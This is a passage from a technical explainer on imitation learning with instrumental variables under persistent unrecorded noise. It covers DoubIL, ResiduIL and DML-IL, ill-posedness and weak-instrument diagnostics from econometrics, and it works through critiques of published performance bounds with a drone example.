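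$$\frac{(1.5 + 3\theta)^2}{4} + 0.05\,(4\theta^2 + 2\theta + 2),$$

and the gain is about −0.48 instead of −0.5. This is a small error next to the clone's −0.25, but the pull is stronger when the instrument says less about the current state. With $s_{t-2}$ as the instrument, the same weight gives −0.43. For the two simulated walking robots, a half-cheetah and an ant, the weight was zero, so the method can run without this help. A safer use of the cloning term might be to start with it and reduce it to zero during training.

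### Solvers without an adversary

The adversary's task of predicting an average error from the past state is a regression problem, and *Parametric Rates for Nonparametric Conditional-Moment Bilevel Optimization* (2026) treats it as one. For a given policy, an inner regression predicts the policy's output from the instrument, and an outer problem adjusts the policy until these predictions match the average outcome. In the example, the inner regression of $\theta s_t$ on $s_{t-1}$ gives $0.75\,\theta s_{t-1}$, and matching this to the recorded actions gives $\theta = -0.5$. The two problems no longer have opposed objectives, but solving the outer one requires accounting for how the inner solution changes with the policy.

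If both players are weighted sums of fixed features, no iterative training is necessary. The inner maximum has a formula, as in the linear example, and minimizing it gives two-stage least squares on those features. *Spectral* methods such as SpecIV, which Sun and others published in 2025, choose the features by learning the functions of the current state that the past state predicts best, along with the functions of the past state that predict them. One loss trains both sets, and the weights are then computed with linear algebra. For ResiduIL, this would replace the game between two networks with an ordinary minimization.

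Whether it would also find the right policy depends on the expert. *Demystifying Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression* (Meunier, Moulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method works well if the features that the instrument predicts best can represent the true function and predictability falls off slowly from one feature to the next. If it falls off quickly, the method needs much more data. If the leading features cannot represent the function, the method fails however strong the instrument is.

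Imitation may be prone to that last failure, because a good pilot quickly corrects the quantities the policy responds to. Suppose the drone also records the air temperature, which the pilot ignores. In the Gaussian example, successive positions have a correlation of 0.75. If successive temperatures were also Gaussian, independent of position and correlated at 0.99, the 28 best-predicted features (excluding the constant) would all be functions of temperature. A method that kept only 20 features would learn nothing about how the pilot steers.

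Meunier, Wornbard and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Aware Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression*, address this mismatch by adding a loss term that favors instrument features that also predict the outcome. In imitation, the outcome is the recorded action, so the drone's past position would get more weight than the temperature. They report that the method stays competitive on a reinforcement learning task, estimating a policy's value from recorded data. Like imitation, that task uses recorded sequences, but it does not test whether the method can recover an expert's policy from actions disturbed by persistent noise.

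## What does a weak instrument cost the imitator?

DoubIL and ResiduIL both try to reduce the projected error, but how well the imitator flies depends on its *true error*, the root mean square difference between its action and the expert's intended action. Averaging over moments with the same past state can hide part of the true error but cannot add to it. The *ill-posedness* of the problem is the largest factor by which the true error can exceed the projected error:

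$$\kappa(\Pi) = \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac{\sqrt{E[(\pi_E(s_t)-\pi(s_t))^2]}}{\text{PRMSE}(\pi)},$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of policies that the imitator may choose from.

In the one-dimensional example, the clone's action differs from the intended action by $0.25\,s_t$. The position has a standard deviation of 2, so the true error is 0.5. The expected current position is 0.75 times the previous one, so the projected error is $0.25 \times 0.75 \times 2 = 0.375$. The ratio of true to projected error is 1.33. Every other wrong gain gives the same ratio, because changing the gain scales both errors equally. For linear policies in one dimension, $\kappa$ is therefore 1 divided by the correlation between the instrument and the state.

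If the past state determined the current one completely, $\kappa$ would be 1. In the earlier example with the tether, a false policy had a projected error of zero, so $\kappa$ is infinite. If the pilot leaves a fraction $\phi$ of the distance at each step, the correlation is $(1+\phi)/2$. This makes $\kappa$ 1.05 for the sluggish pilot, who removes 10 per cent of the distance, and 1.67 for the brisk one, who removes 80 per cent.

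Using a longer history strengthens the instrument. In the example, predicting the current position from the last two positions instead of one lowers $\kappa$ from 1.33 to 1.25, and a very long history lowers it to about 1.15. The older positions help show how much of the latest gust carried over from earlier gusts.

### Errors that averaging hides

The ratio can be far larger for flexible policies, even with the same data. Suppose the imitator's error is a wavy function of the position, too far left in some places and too far right in others. Drones that started from the same past position are now spread over several of these places, so their errors largely cancel in the average. With Gaussian shocks, one can compute the effect exactly for the Hermite polynomials, a standard family of wavy functions. The projection multiplies the polynomial of degree $n$ by $0.75^n$, so the ratio is 1.33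 for a straight line, 4.2 for degree 5 and 17.8 for degree 10. A class that contains all of these polynomials has infinite ill-posedness, although in the Gaussian case only one policy has a projected error of exactly zero.

*On rate optimality for ill-posed inverse problems in econometrics* (2007) distinguishes *mildly* ill-posed problems, in which the shrinkage follows a power law, from *severely* ill-posed ones, in which it is exponential. The Gaussian example is severely ill-posed, so each further degree of detail in the policy multiplies the amount of data needed. Detecting an error of degree 10 takes about 315 times as much data as it would without the shrinkage. The usual remedy is to limit the class to smooth policies, which keeps $\kappa$ finite but introduces bias if the expert's policy has sharp features.

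### From wrong actions to lost reward

Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ expects over a run of $T$ steps, with the reward at each step between −1 and 1. Swamy and colleagues state that a policy with a projected error of at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le c\,\kappa\,\varepsilon\,T^2.$$

The first of the proof's three steps uses the definition of ill-posedness to convert the projected error into a bound of $\kappa\varepsilon$ on the true error. For the clone, this bound is $1.33 \times 0.375 = 0.5$.

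The next step uses the noise from the wind, which disturbs both policies' actions. Each policy therefore produces a spread of executed actions, and the two spreads mostly overlap if the intended actions are close together. The proof measures the mismatch by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The constant $c$ limits how fast this distance can grow as the intended actions move apart. Swamy and colleagues give $c = 1/2$ for standard normal noise, though about 0.4 would be enough. The disturbance in the example has variance 2, which allows $c = 0.28$. Quieter noise requires a larger $c$ because the spreads overlap less, and without noise no finite $c$ exists.

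The last step is a result by Kakade and Langford from 2002, the performance difference lemma. Follow the expert's run, and at each step ask how much reward one would lose by handing control to the imitator there instead of one step later. These losses add up to the whole gap. A single different action can affect the reward of all the remaining steps, so each loss is at most of order $T$ times the mismatch. Since there are $T$ of them, the total is of order $T^2$. (Strictly, the future reward can lie anywhere between $-T$ and $T$, so the printed proof misses a factor of two. It also ignores that fewer steps remain later in the run, and if the average mismatch is the same at every step the two omissions almost cancel.)

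For the clone, the bound is $0.14\,T^2$. Since no two policies can differ by more than $2T$, the bound is informative only for runs of up to 14 steps. For a policy with a gain of −0.48, which has a true error of 0.04, it is informative up to about 177 steps.

If the wind differs from the one in the demonstrations, Swamy and colleagues must also assume that the demonstrations cover every part of the state space that the imitator reaches in the new wind. A policy with no projected error would then do as well as the expert would have done in that wind.

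### A gap in the proof

In the proof, the future reward is a function $Q(s,a)$ of the current state and executed action. With persistent noise these two are not enough, because the recorded states are not Markov and the shock $u_t$ also disturbs the next action. So the state has to include the shock carried over from the previous step.

Once it does, the second step breaks down. The enlarged state at the next step consists of $s_{t+1}$ and $u_t$. In the drone example,

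$$s_{t+1} - s_t - u_{t-1} - u_t$$

is exactly the intended action. Two policies that intend different actions, by however little, therefore never lead to the same enlarged state, and the total variation distance between the outcomes is 1. The noise blurred the difference only as long as the proof ignored part of it. Shao and colleagues also leave the noise out of $Q$ when they extend the bound to experts who see more than the imitator. The inequality may still be true, but neither proof establishes it for noise that persists.

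We can repair the argument by assuming that a small nudge has a small effect on future reward. Suppose the reward falls by at most 1 for each metre the drone is further from its line. When the clone is flying, a nudge of $\delta$ metres shrinks to three quarters of its size at each step, so it lowers the total future reward by at most $4\delta$. The clone's action is wrong by at most 0.5 on average, so its total loss is at most $4 \times 0.5 \times T = 2T$. If the reward is minus the distance from the line, the actual loss is about $0.66\,T$. This bound doesn't need $c$, works with the enlarged state and grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. But it requires knowing that the imitator's errors die out, and a weak instrument makes it harder to rule out a policy under which they don't.

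### A brick on a frozen lake

Longer noise forces the imitator to use an older state, which usually predicts less. Shao and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ cannot fall as the instrument moves further back within the same recordings, provided that the instrument is the whole history up to that point. The reason is that a shorter history contains no information that the longer one lacks. (One line of their proof treats a quantity as known from the shorter history when it isn't, but averaging over histories repairs it.)

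Swamy and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a brick that slides on a frozen lake. The state consists of the brick's position and velocity, and a controller pushes the brick towards a fixed point with the linear policy that minimizes a quadratic cost. They disturbed each push with the current shock and the last $H$ shocks, all standard normal, and simulated 1,000 runs of 200 steps for each setting. For linear policies they used the bound

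$$\kappa \le \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(E[s_t s_t^\top])}{\lambda_{\min}(E[\hat s_t \hat s_t^\top])}},$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the average current state given $s_{t-H}$. The numerator is the variance of the state in the direction in which it varies most. The denominator is the variance of the prediction in the direction in which it varies least. The bound rose with $H$, as they expected.

The trouble comes from how they computed the prediction $\hat s_t$. They found it too small, compared with the noise, to estimate from the runs, so they used the formula $\hat s_t = (A+BK)^H s_{t-H}$ instead. Here $A$ and $B$ describe the physics and $K$ is the expert's gain, so the formula applies the expert's corrections for $H$ steps but leaves out the wind. In the one-dimensional example, it predicts that a drone 4 metres out will be 2 metres out one step later. This misses the extra metre that the lasting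 gust adds.

| Earlier shocks still present ($H$) | Exact $\kappa$ in the example | $\kappa$ by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.63 | 32 |
| 10 | 7.26 | 1,024 |

The direction of their finding holds in the example, but the exact value grows by only about three quarters with each additional step, while the formula's value doubles. The formula can also underestimate. If the pilot overcorrects, with a gain of −1.5, the formula gives 2 for $H = 1$ but the exact value is 4, because the lasting gust and the overcorrection push in opposite directions.

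Even with the right prediction, the eigenvalue bound depends on the units of measurement. If the drone's state also includes the air temperature, with a standard deviation of 1 degree and a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next, the worst ratio over linear policies is still 1.33. The bound is 2.0, and it rises to 202 if the position is recorded in centimetres. The smallest *canonical correlation* is a better measure. It is the correlation between the instrument and the combination of state variables that the instrument predicts worst. For linear policies, $\kappa$ is 1 divided by this number, whatever the units.

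### What economists check

Ill-posedness is a property of the system and does not depend on the amount of data. Economists usually check for weak instruments with the *first-stage F statistic*, which does depend on the amount of data. With one instrument, $F$ is the square of the first-stage coefficient divided by its standard error. If the data consist of one triple of past state, current state and action from each of $n$ separate flights, the observations are independent and $F$ is roughly $n/(\kappa^2-1)$. With 100 flights of the two-shock example, $F$ is about 129 if the instrument is $s_{t-1}$, 16 if it is $s_{t-2}$ and 3.6 if it is $s_{t-3}$.

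*Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments* (Staiger and Stock, 1997) analyzes the case where $F$ stays small however large the sample. The two-stage estimate is then biased toward the ordinary regression estimate, which for an imitator is the clone's gain. This happens because the first stage fits some of the wind by chance, and the second stage uses that part along with the rest. With many instruments or a fairly strong set of them, the remaining bias is about $1/F$ of the bias of ordinary regression. By this approximation, an imitator in the example would on average find a gain of about −0.475 at $F = 10$ and about −0.375 at $F = 2$.

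A large sample does not by itself protect against weak instruments. Staiger and Stock re-examined a 1991 study by Angrist and Krueger, who used the records of more than 329,000 people to estimate how much an additional year of school raises earnings. The instruments were a person's quarter of birth and its combinations with other variables. In several versions, $F$ was below 5. Two-stage least squares with many instruments gave nearly the same return as ordinary regression, 6 per cent, while a more robust method with fewer instruments gave 8 to 10 per cent. An imitator that uses every old state as an instrument runs the same risk, which limits the gain from long histories.

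Weak instruments also make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. These intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, but Staiger and Stock show that with weak instruments they need not cover the true value 95 per cent of the time, even in the limit. The common rule of thumb that an estimate can be trusted if $F$ is above 10 comes from their work, according to *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021).

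Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, found this threshold much too low for tests with a single instrument. To have a true error rate of 5 per cent, a test that uses the critical value 1.96 needs $F$ above 104.7. If the threshold stays at 10, the critical value has to rise to 3.43. In 57 articles from the *American Economic Review*, at least half of the results that had passed the usual standard became insignificant under either correction. Adjusting the critical value according to $F$ kept almost four fifths of those results significant. With 100 flights, $s_{t-1}$ passes both thresholds, $s_{t-2}$ passes only the threshold of 10, and $s_{t-3}$ fails both.

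Lee and his co-authors also show that the usual interval is safe at any $F$ if the correlation between the errors of the two stages is below 0.565 in absolute value. This correlation is 0.53 in the two-shock example with $s_{t-1}$ as the instrument, but 0.64 with three shocks and $s_{t-2}$. An imitator can't rely on this exception because computing the correlation requires knowing the noise.

Staiger and Stock also assume that errors are uncorrelated over time, which persistent noise violates by definition. If the imitator uses every step of a flight, ordinary standard errors for the gain in the example are about a quarter too small. The thresholds of Lee and colleagues remain valid as long as the standard errors allow for the correlation. Andrews, Stock and Sun, in *Weak Instruments and What to do About Them*, note that most earlier reviews also assumed errors of constant variance, an assumption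 that a drone flying through both calm and gusty places would violate.

The method econometricians recommend most is the Anderson–Rubin test of 1949, which takes a candidate gain, computes the errors it leaves, and checks whether the instrument predicts them. At the true gain, the instrument does not predict the errors, however weak it is. The confidence set contains every gain that passes the test. With 100 flights and sample averages equal to their expected values, $s_{t-1}$ gives a set from −0.71 to −0.33, which excludes the clone. With $s_{t-3}$, the set has no upper or lower limit because the instrument is so weak. Staiger and Stock warn, however, that with more instruments than coefficients, an invalid instrument can make the set narrow or even empty.

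### Checks for a neural policy

The Anderson–Rubin idea carries over best because it tests one candidate at a time, however the candidate was built. An imitator can train a network on half of the flights and use the other half to check whether a few chosen functions of the past state predict the network's errors. If they do, that is strong evidence against the policy, provided the instrument is valid. Passing the check is less informative for a network than for a single gain, because a network with wavy errors may also pass, and nobody can list all the networks that would.

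The $F$ statistic and the canonical correlations apply only partly to a neural network policy. If all layers except the last are frozen, the policy is linear in the features that the frozen layers compute. Measuring how well the past state predicts each combination of these features then shows whether the instrument is strong enough to estimate the last layer's weights. This test does not detect errors that the features cannot represent, and the features should be learned from different flights than those used to compute the statistic.

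The thresholds of 10 and 104.7 were derived for linear equations with a small, fixed number of coefficients, so they do not carry over to neural policies, for which there seems to be no accepted threshold. Stock, Wright and Yogo's *A Survey of Weak Instruments and Weak Identification* describes the corresponding problem for the generalized method of moments, where weak identification may affect only some of the parameters and makes the usual confidence intervals misleading even in large samples. The theory of Dikkala and colleagues covers neural networks but guarantees only a small projected error, and it needs a separate assumption about the strength of the instrument to bound the true error. Swamy and colleagues computed $\kappa$ for the linear brick but not for the networks in their other experiments.

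An easy partial substitute is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare those with equally low projected errors. If their actions differ in states the expert often visited, the instrument has not determined the policy there. Similar actions are weaker evidence that it has, because networks trained the same way tend to learn the same smooth functions, whether or not these match the expert's policy.

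## What if the expert also saw something that was not recorded?

So far the expert and the imitator have worked from the same state, and only the wind has been missing from the log. But experts often know more than the log contains. A drone pilot may turn because a map shows a no-fly zone, while the imitator has only positions and commands, which don't show the reason for the turn.

Shao and colleagues put both kinds of missing variable into one model. They split the hidden confounder at each step into $u_t^o$, which the expert observes, and $u_t^\varepsilon$, which nobody observes. The recorded action is

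$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^\varepsilon.$$

Both parts may change during a run and may affect the next state. The reward can depend on $u_t^o$ but not directly on the noise. Earlier work mostly handled one part at a time. The TCN model includes only the noise, while a separate 2022 paper by Swamy and co-authors includes only a hidden context that stays fixed for a whole run.

In their 2026 conference slides, Shao and colleagues list the hazard that makes a driver brake as something the expert sees, not as noise.

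### Why the two parts need opposite treatment

In the main example, an airline's expert sets a profit margin, knowing about seasons and events that the dataset leaves out. Operating costs, which the expert does not know when setting the margin, are then added to the price.

Suppose a trade fair leads the expert to raise the margin by 30 dollars for several months, while expensive fuel adds 20 dollars for a few weeks. Recent prices are then 50 dollars above normal. If the fair is still on, the imitator should raise its own margin by 30 dollars but leave out the other 20, because the fuel cost will be added to its price anyway. An imitator that regresses prices on the whole history tends to continue both increases, so it may charge 70 dollars above normal once the fuel cost is added. An imitator that ignores the history cannot detect the fair.

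The two increases differ in how long they last. If no cost lasts longer than $k$ steps, prices from more than $k$ steps ago may still carry information about the fair, but they carry none about today's fuel cost.

### The restriction for histories

Let $h_t = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t)$ be everything recorded up to the current state. The imitator can't compute $\pi_E(s_t, u_t^o)$, so Shao and colleagues aim for its best prediction from the history,

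$$\pi_h(h_t) = E[\pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) \mid h_t].$$

Averaging the recorded action given the same history gives

$$E[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi_h(h_t) + E[u_t^\varepsilon \mid h_t].$$

The left side is what cloning on histories learns, and the last term is its bias. Now average both sides over all histories that share the same beginning $h_{t-k}$:

$$E[a_t \mid h_{t-k}] = E[\pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] + E[u_t^\varepsilon \mid h_{t-k}].$$

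If the old history says nothing about the current noise, the last term equals the noise's overall mean, which is zero. What remains is

$$E[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

This is a conditional moment restriction with the old history as the instrument.

This step requires the current noise to have mean zero given *everything* in $h_{t-k}$. Independence between disturbances exactly $k$ steps apart doesn't guarantee this, as the example of the shock that returns two steps later showed. Even independence from each older disturbance separately isn't enough. If the sign of the current disturbance were the product of the signs of two older ones, neither would predict it alone, but both together would.

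The old history also contains traces of what the expert saw, and these traces must not predict the noise either. For example, suppose fuel costs more in the holiday season. If the season can be inferred from the old history, the history can also be used to predict the fuel cost. The imitator would then mistake the predictable part of that cost for a margin the expert intended.

### How DML-IL works

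To solve the restriction, Shao and colleagues propose DML-IL, whose printed algorithm has two stages:

1. Fit a *rollout model*, a mixture of Gaussian curves whose parameters come from a neural network. Given $h_{t-k}$, it generates the rest of the history, $\hat h_t$, and the next action, $\hat a_t$.
2. Draw old histories from the data, let the model complete each one, and train the policy to predict $\hat a_t$ from $\hat h_t$ with the smallest squared error.

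The model generates all $k$ missing steps together, which avoids the error that C2L introduces by repeating a one-step simulation. But step 2 has a more basic problem. If a perfect rollout model draws $\hat h_t$ and $\hat a_t$ jointly, the generated pairs have the same distribution as the recorded ones, including the link that the noise creates between history and action, so fitting a policy to them gives the clone.

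Drawing the history and the action separately, given the same $h_{t-k}$, removes that link but causes a different error. The generated history starts with $h_{t-k}$, and its later steps don't help predict an action drawn separately. The best prediction is therefore $E[a_t \mid h_{t-k}]$, which ignores the last $k$ steps.

The restriction compares two averages. For each old history, one has to average the actions and average the policy's outputs over many completions, and only then square the difference. The one-dimensional example shows how much this matters, with the previous position as the instrument:

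| What the second stage compares | Policy that uses the current position | Policy that uses the last two positions |
|---|---|---|
| One joint draw of history and action | $-0.25\,s_t$ | $0.07\,s_t - 0.43\,s_{t-1}$ |
| One separate draw of each | $-0.28\,s_t$ | $-0.375\,s_{t-1}$ |
| The average of each | $-0.5\,s_t$ | No unique answer |

It is unclear which version Shao and colleagues ran. Their pseudocode fits the rollout model to history and action together and pairs one draw of each, as in the first row. In their appendix, they say that the second stage uses a score from their earlier work, which would be the last row. In their list of network sizes, the rollout model outputs $k$ states and no action, so $\hat a_t$ must have come from somewhere else. They report that DML-IL did better than cloning in simulation, so the code they ran probably did not follow the first row literally.

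### Double machine learning

The score comes from DML-IV, which Shao, Soleymani and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decision Policies with Instrumental Variables through Double Machine Learning*, developed for ordinary instrumental variable problems. Shao, Soleymani and colleagues (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions*, extended it to DML-CMR, which covers any restriction of this form. In the notation of imitation, both methods first learn two functions of the old history:

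$$m(h_{t-k}) = E[a_t \mid h_{t-k}], \qquad g_\pi(h_{t-k}) = E[\pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}].$$

Ordinary regression gives $m$. As in DeepIV, $g_\pi$ is the average of the policy's outputs over a learned distribution. The policy is then trained to minimize the squared projected error, $E[(m - g_\pi)^2]$.

*Double machine learning* (DML), which Chernozhukov and others published in 2018, is a general approach to two-stage estimation meant to keep errors in the first stage from spoiling the second. One of its two ingredients is *cross-fitting*, a fuller form of the sample splitting that would help DoubIL. Cross-fitting splits the data into several parts and, for each part, uses first-stage models trained only on the others. DML-IL splits by whole trajectories, which is sensible because neighbouring steps of one flight share shocks. It trains a single policy on all the parts, so no data are wasted.

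The other ingredient is a *Neyman orthogonal* score, meaning that small first-stage errors change the expected score only to second order at the true policy. With this score and some further conditions, the policy's parameters can converge at the rate $N^{-1/2}$ in the sample size $N$, even if the first-stage models converge only slightly faster than $N^{-1/4}$. Shao and his co-authors state this result for both methods, and say that it also holds for DML-IL with cross-fitting.

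The score passes the derivative test only because it is the square of a quantity that is zero at the true policy. Small changes in the *policy* therefore also affect it only to second order. In the one-dimensional example, the score is $(1.5 + 3\theta)^2/4$, which is flat at $\theta = -0.5$. Shao and colleagues' conditions for DML-CMR require the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters to stay away from zero, and the score to have positive variance at the true policy, where it is always zero. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply to the score as printed.

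Nor does the score remove the effect of first-stage errors. For any estimate $\hat g_\pi$ built from other data,

$$E[(a_t - \hat g_\pi)^2] = E[(m - \hat g_\pi)^2] + E[\text{Var}(a_t \mid h_{t-k})].$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so with an exact $m$, the same policy minimizes both the new loss and the standard two-stage loss on the left, however wrong $\hat g_\pi$ may be. With the DoubIL example's first-stage slope of 0.70 instead of 0.75, both losses give the same gain as in that example, about −0.54. Halving the first-stage error to 0.025 gives −0.52, so the error in the gain also roughly halves. An orthogonal method would cut it to about a quarter.

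The new score can still help when both first-stage models err in the same way. If heavy regularization shrinks both predictions by a fifteenth, the action slope goes from −0.375 to −0.35 and the position slope from 0.75 to 0.70, so their ratio is still −0.5. Another option is to multiply the *recorded* error $a_t - \theta s_t$ by the first-stage prediction and require the average product to be zero. This gives −0.5 whether the prediction uses 0.70 or 0.75, because any nonzero multiple of the previous position works equally well as an instrument. ResiduIL's game has the same structure, with an adversary in place of the prediction.

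### Why many history policies pass

The table had no unique answer for the policy that uses two positions, and the reason has nothing to do with estimation. The instrument $h_{t-k}$ is part of the policy's own input $h_t$. A history policy can therefore compute the *surprise*

$$w_t = s_t - E[s_t \mid h_{t-k}],$$

the part of the current state that the old history didn't predict. By construction the surprise averages to zero given $h_{t-k}$. If $\pi$ satisfies the restriction, so does $\pi + \lambda w_t$ for every number $\lambda$.

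In the one-dimensional example, with the previous position as the instrument, the surprise is $s_t - 0.75\,s_{t-1}$, with a standard deviation of about 1.32. All of the policies below have a projected error of exactly zero:

| $\lambda$ | Policy | True error | State variance in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $-s_t + 0.375\,s_{t-1}$ | 0.66 | 2.3 |
| 0 | $-0.5\,s_t$ (the expert's) | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | $-0.375\,s_{t-1}$ | 0.66 | 8.5 |
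| 0.57 | $0.07\,s_t - 0.43\,s_{t-1}$ | 0.76 | 9.8 |

The surprise contains the latest gust, so a policy with a negative $\lambda$ steers against the wind and flies straighter than the expert, while one with a positive $\lambda$ steers with the wind. The restriction holds equally well for all of these policies, including those with $\lambda$ above 4/3, which make the drone's swings grow without limit.

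The last row is the clone from the first section that took the previous action as an extra input, rewritten in terms of positions. Cloning on the full history always satisfies the restriction, because the prediction $E[a_t \mid h_t]$, averaged over all continuations of an old history $h_{t-k}$, equals $E[a_t \mid h_{t-k}]$. A method that searches all history policies for one with zero projected error may therefore return the clone it was meant to replace.

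Shao and colleagues claim that their assumptions give "point identification of the history-dependent policy". They check the three conditions for an instrument, but relevance holds trivially. The distribution of $h_t$ given $h_{t-k}$ depends on $h_{t-k}$ because $h_t$ contains $h_{t-k}$, even if the old history carries no information about the current state.

The ill-posedness is therefore infinite when the class of history policies is unrestricted. As Shao and colleagues define it, it can also be infinite because the numerator is the distance from the policy to $\pi_E$, which uses information the imitator lacks. If that extra information matters at all, even the ideal $\pi_h$ has a positive distance and a projected error of zero, which makes the ratio infinite. Measuring the distance to $\pi_h$ instead would fix the second problem but not the first.

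### Restricting the policy

The restriction has a unique solution only if the class contains no two different policies whose difference averages to zero given every old history. Limiting how the policy uses the current state isn't enough to ensure this. For example, if the policy has the form $\theta s_t + f(h_{t-k})$ and $f$ is unrestricted, then $f$ can subtract $\theta$ times the state predicted from the old history. This leaves $\theta$ times the surprise, the difference between the actual and predicted state, which averages to zero given the old history and so can be added to any solution to produce another.

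In the setting DML-IV was designed for, the unknown function may depend on a context $C$ that is also in the conditioning set, but Shao and colleagues require a separate instrument $Z$ that affects the input even when $C$ is held fixed. In DML-IL, the whole old history plays the part of $C$, which leaves nothing to serve as $Z$. The networks, at their published sizes, have the same problem, because the rollout model receives the three latest states of the old history and the policy receives those three as well as the $k$ generated ones.

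One remedy is to use instruments that go further back in time than the policy's inputs. Suppose the policy is linear in $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$, and the instruments are $s_{t-1}$ and $s_{t-2}$. The solution is unique because $s_{t-2}$ is not an input but still helps to predict $s_t$. However, the true error can be up to 2.33 times the projected error, compared with 1.25 times for a policy that uses only the current position with the same instruments.

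A short memory conflicts with the purpose of the history, which is to reveal what the expert saw. Let the pilot in the example follow a line at position $c$, which the pilot knows and the log omits. It stays fixed during each flight and varies between flights with variance 3, so that

$$a_t = -0.5\,(s_t - c) + u_t + u_{t-1}.$$

Past positions now carry information about $c$, which also influences the current action, so exclusion fails unless the policy uses all of that information. With a policy that uses only the current position and $s_{t-1}$ as the instrument, the gain is −0.25. With the two-position policy from the last paragraph, the result is $-0.83\,s_t + 0.5\,s_{t-1}$, whereas the best prediction of the pilot's intended action from those two positions is $-0.38\,s_t + 0.12\,s_{t-1}$. The policy has to use all the information about $c$ in the older history, but it also has to leave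 out some part of the history to serve as the instrument.

Knowing the form of the policy can solve this problem. If the pilot responds only to the distance from a line that does not move, the average position over a long flight gives $c$. Subtracting that average from both positions leaves the original example, and the ratio is −0.5. Economists handle a firm's fixed trait in much the same way. If the hidden variable changes during the flight, we would need a similar assumption about how it changes and how the expert responds to it.

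A noisy measurement of the hidden variable may also help. Bo and Ghassami use this measurement and the previous state as two *proxies* for the hidden variable, in a method based on proximal causal inference. They assume that once the hidden variable is known, the expert's actual state carries no further information about what the expert would do in any given state. A persistent, unrecorded wind would violate this assumption unless the hidden variable includes it.

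### The extended performance bound

For a policy with a projected error of $\varepsilon$ and an ill-posedness of $\nu$, Shao and colleagues state that over a run of $T$ steps

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi_h) \le T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta).$$

The first term is the bound of Swamy and colleagues, with the same constant $c$. The new term accounts for what the imitator can't infer. Here $\delta$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between $u_t^o$ and its average given the history. The proof adds and subtracts a value function in which this average replaces the true $u_t^o$. The replacement adds an error of at most $T\delta$ for the expert's action and the same for the imitator's, at each of $T$ steps.

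This $\delta$ can be large even when the history leaves little doubt about $u_t^o$. Let $u_t^o$ be 1 during a holiday and 0 otherwise, and suppose the history never settles which it is. The average of $u_t^o$ given the history is then always strictly between 0 and 1 (0.9 when a holiday is 90 per cent likely), so it never equals $u_t^o$. The distance is therefore 1 and the bound is at least $2T^2$, although two policies can differ by at most $2T$ in total reward. A more useful bound would depend on how much the expert's *action* still varies once the history is known, which might be very little.

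If the expert has no extra information, or if the history reveals all of it, $\delta$ is zero and the bound reduces to that of Swamy and colleagues. It is then informative only if the policy class is narrow enough to keep $\nu$ finite.

For the opposite case, with expert knowledge but no noise, Shao and colleagues give the bound $T^2(2\varepsilon/\sqrt{d} + 2\delta)$, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is now the ordinary cloning error. The constant appears to be inverted, because the inequality in their proof gives $\sqrt{d}/2$ instead of $2/\sqrt{d}$. The inequality also sets the total variation distance between two fixed actions equal to half the sum of their coordinate differences, but without noise, two different actions have a distance of 1 however close they are. This case therefore also needs something like the earlier assumption that a small nudge has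 a small effect on future reward.

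## Can the data show that an instrument is valid?

Of the three conditions for an instrument, only relevance can be checked from the data alone, because it involves only recorded variables. Independence and exclusion also involve the confounder, which is not recorded. Several tests for these two conditions exist, but each uses an assumption in place of the missing information.

### Comparing the clone with the instrumented policy

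Swamy and colleagues suggest testing whether a set of demonstrations contains persistent noise by training one policy by cloning and another with an instrument, then comparing their actions. If the instrumented policy is correct, the difference at each state is the bias of cloning, which is $0.25\,s_t$ in the one-dimensional example. In a simulated lunar lander, they used this comparison to map where in the state space the noise had biased the clone most.

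Economists have a formal version of this comparison, which Hausman published in 1978. For a single gain, the statistic is

$$H = \frac{(\hat\theta_{IV} - \hat\theta_{BC})^2}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{IV}) - \text{Var}(\hat\theta_{BC})}.$$

Without confounding, both estimates converge on the same gain, and $H$ exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. In the example, suppose each of 100 flights supplies one triple of past state, current state and action. $H$ is then about 16 with $s_{t-1}$ as the instrument, but only about 0.5 with $s_{t-3}$, which is valid but weak. To have an even chance of detecting the wind, we need about 24 flights with $s_{t-1}$ and about 840 with $s_{t-3}$, so a small gap between the estimates may only mean that the instrument is weak.

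An invalid instrument can also make the clone's error look smaller than it is. When the wind fades but keeps 80 per cent of its strength at each step, the clone's gain is −0.07 and the estimate using the previous state as the instrument is −0.13. The gap of 0.06 is a seventh of the clone's actual error. If the wind stays constant for a whole flight, both methods return a gain of zero once the drone hovers, so there is no gap.

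The test can also indicate persistent noise when there is none. Suppose the noise lasts a single step, so cloning is safe, but the pilot reacts with a delay and intends $-0.5\,s_t - 0.1\,s_{t-1}$. Cloning on the current position alone gives a gain of −0.55, while the instrument gives −0.72 because exclusion fails. Someone who trusted the instrument would wrongly attribute the difference to a persistent wind.

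Such a comparison is more useful when one instrument is already known to be valid. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* that a Hausman-type test can then check other candidates against the valid instrument, but does not help to find that first instrument. For example, if someone had jolted the drone at random and logged the jolts, an imitator could check whether $s_{t-1}$ as an instrument gives the same gain as the jolts.

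### Do two instruments agree?

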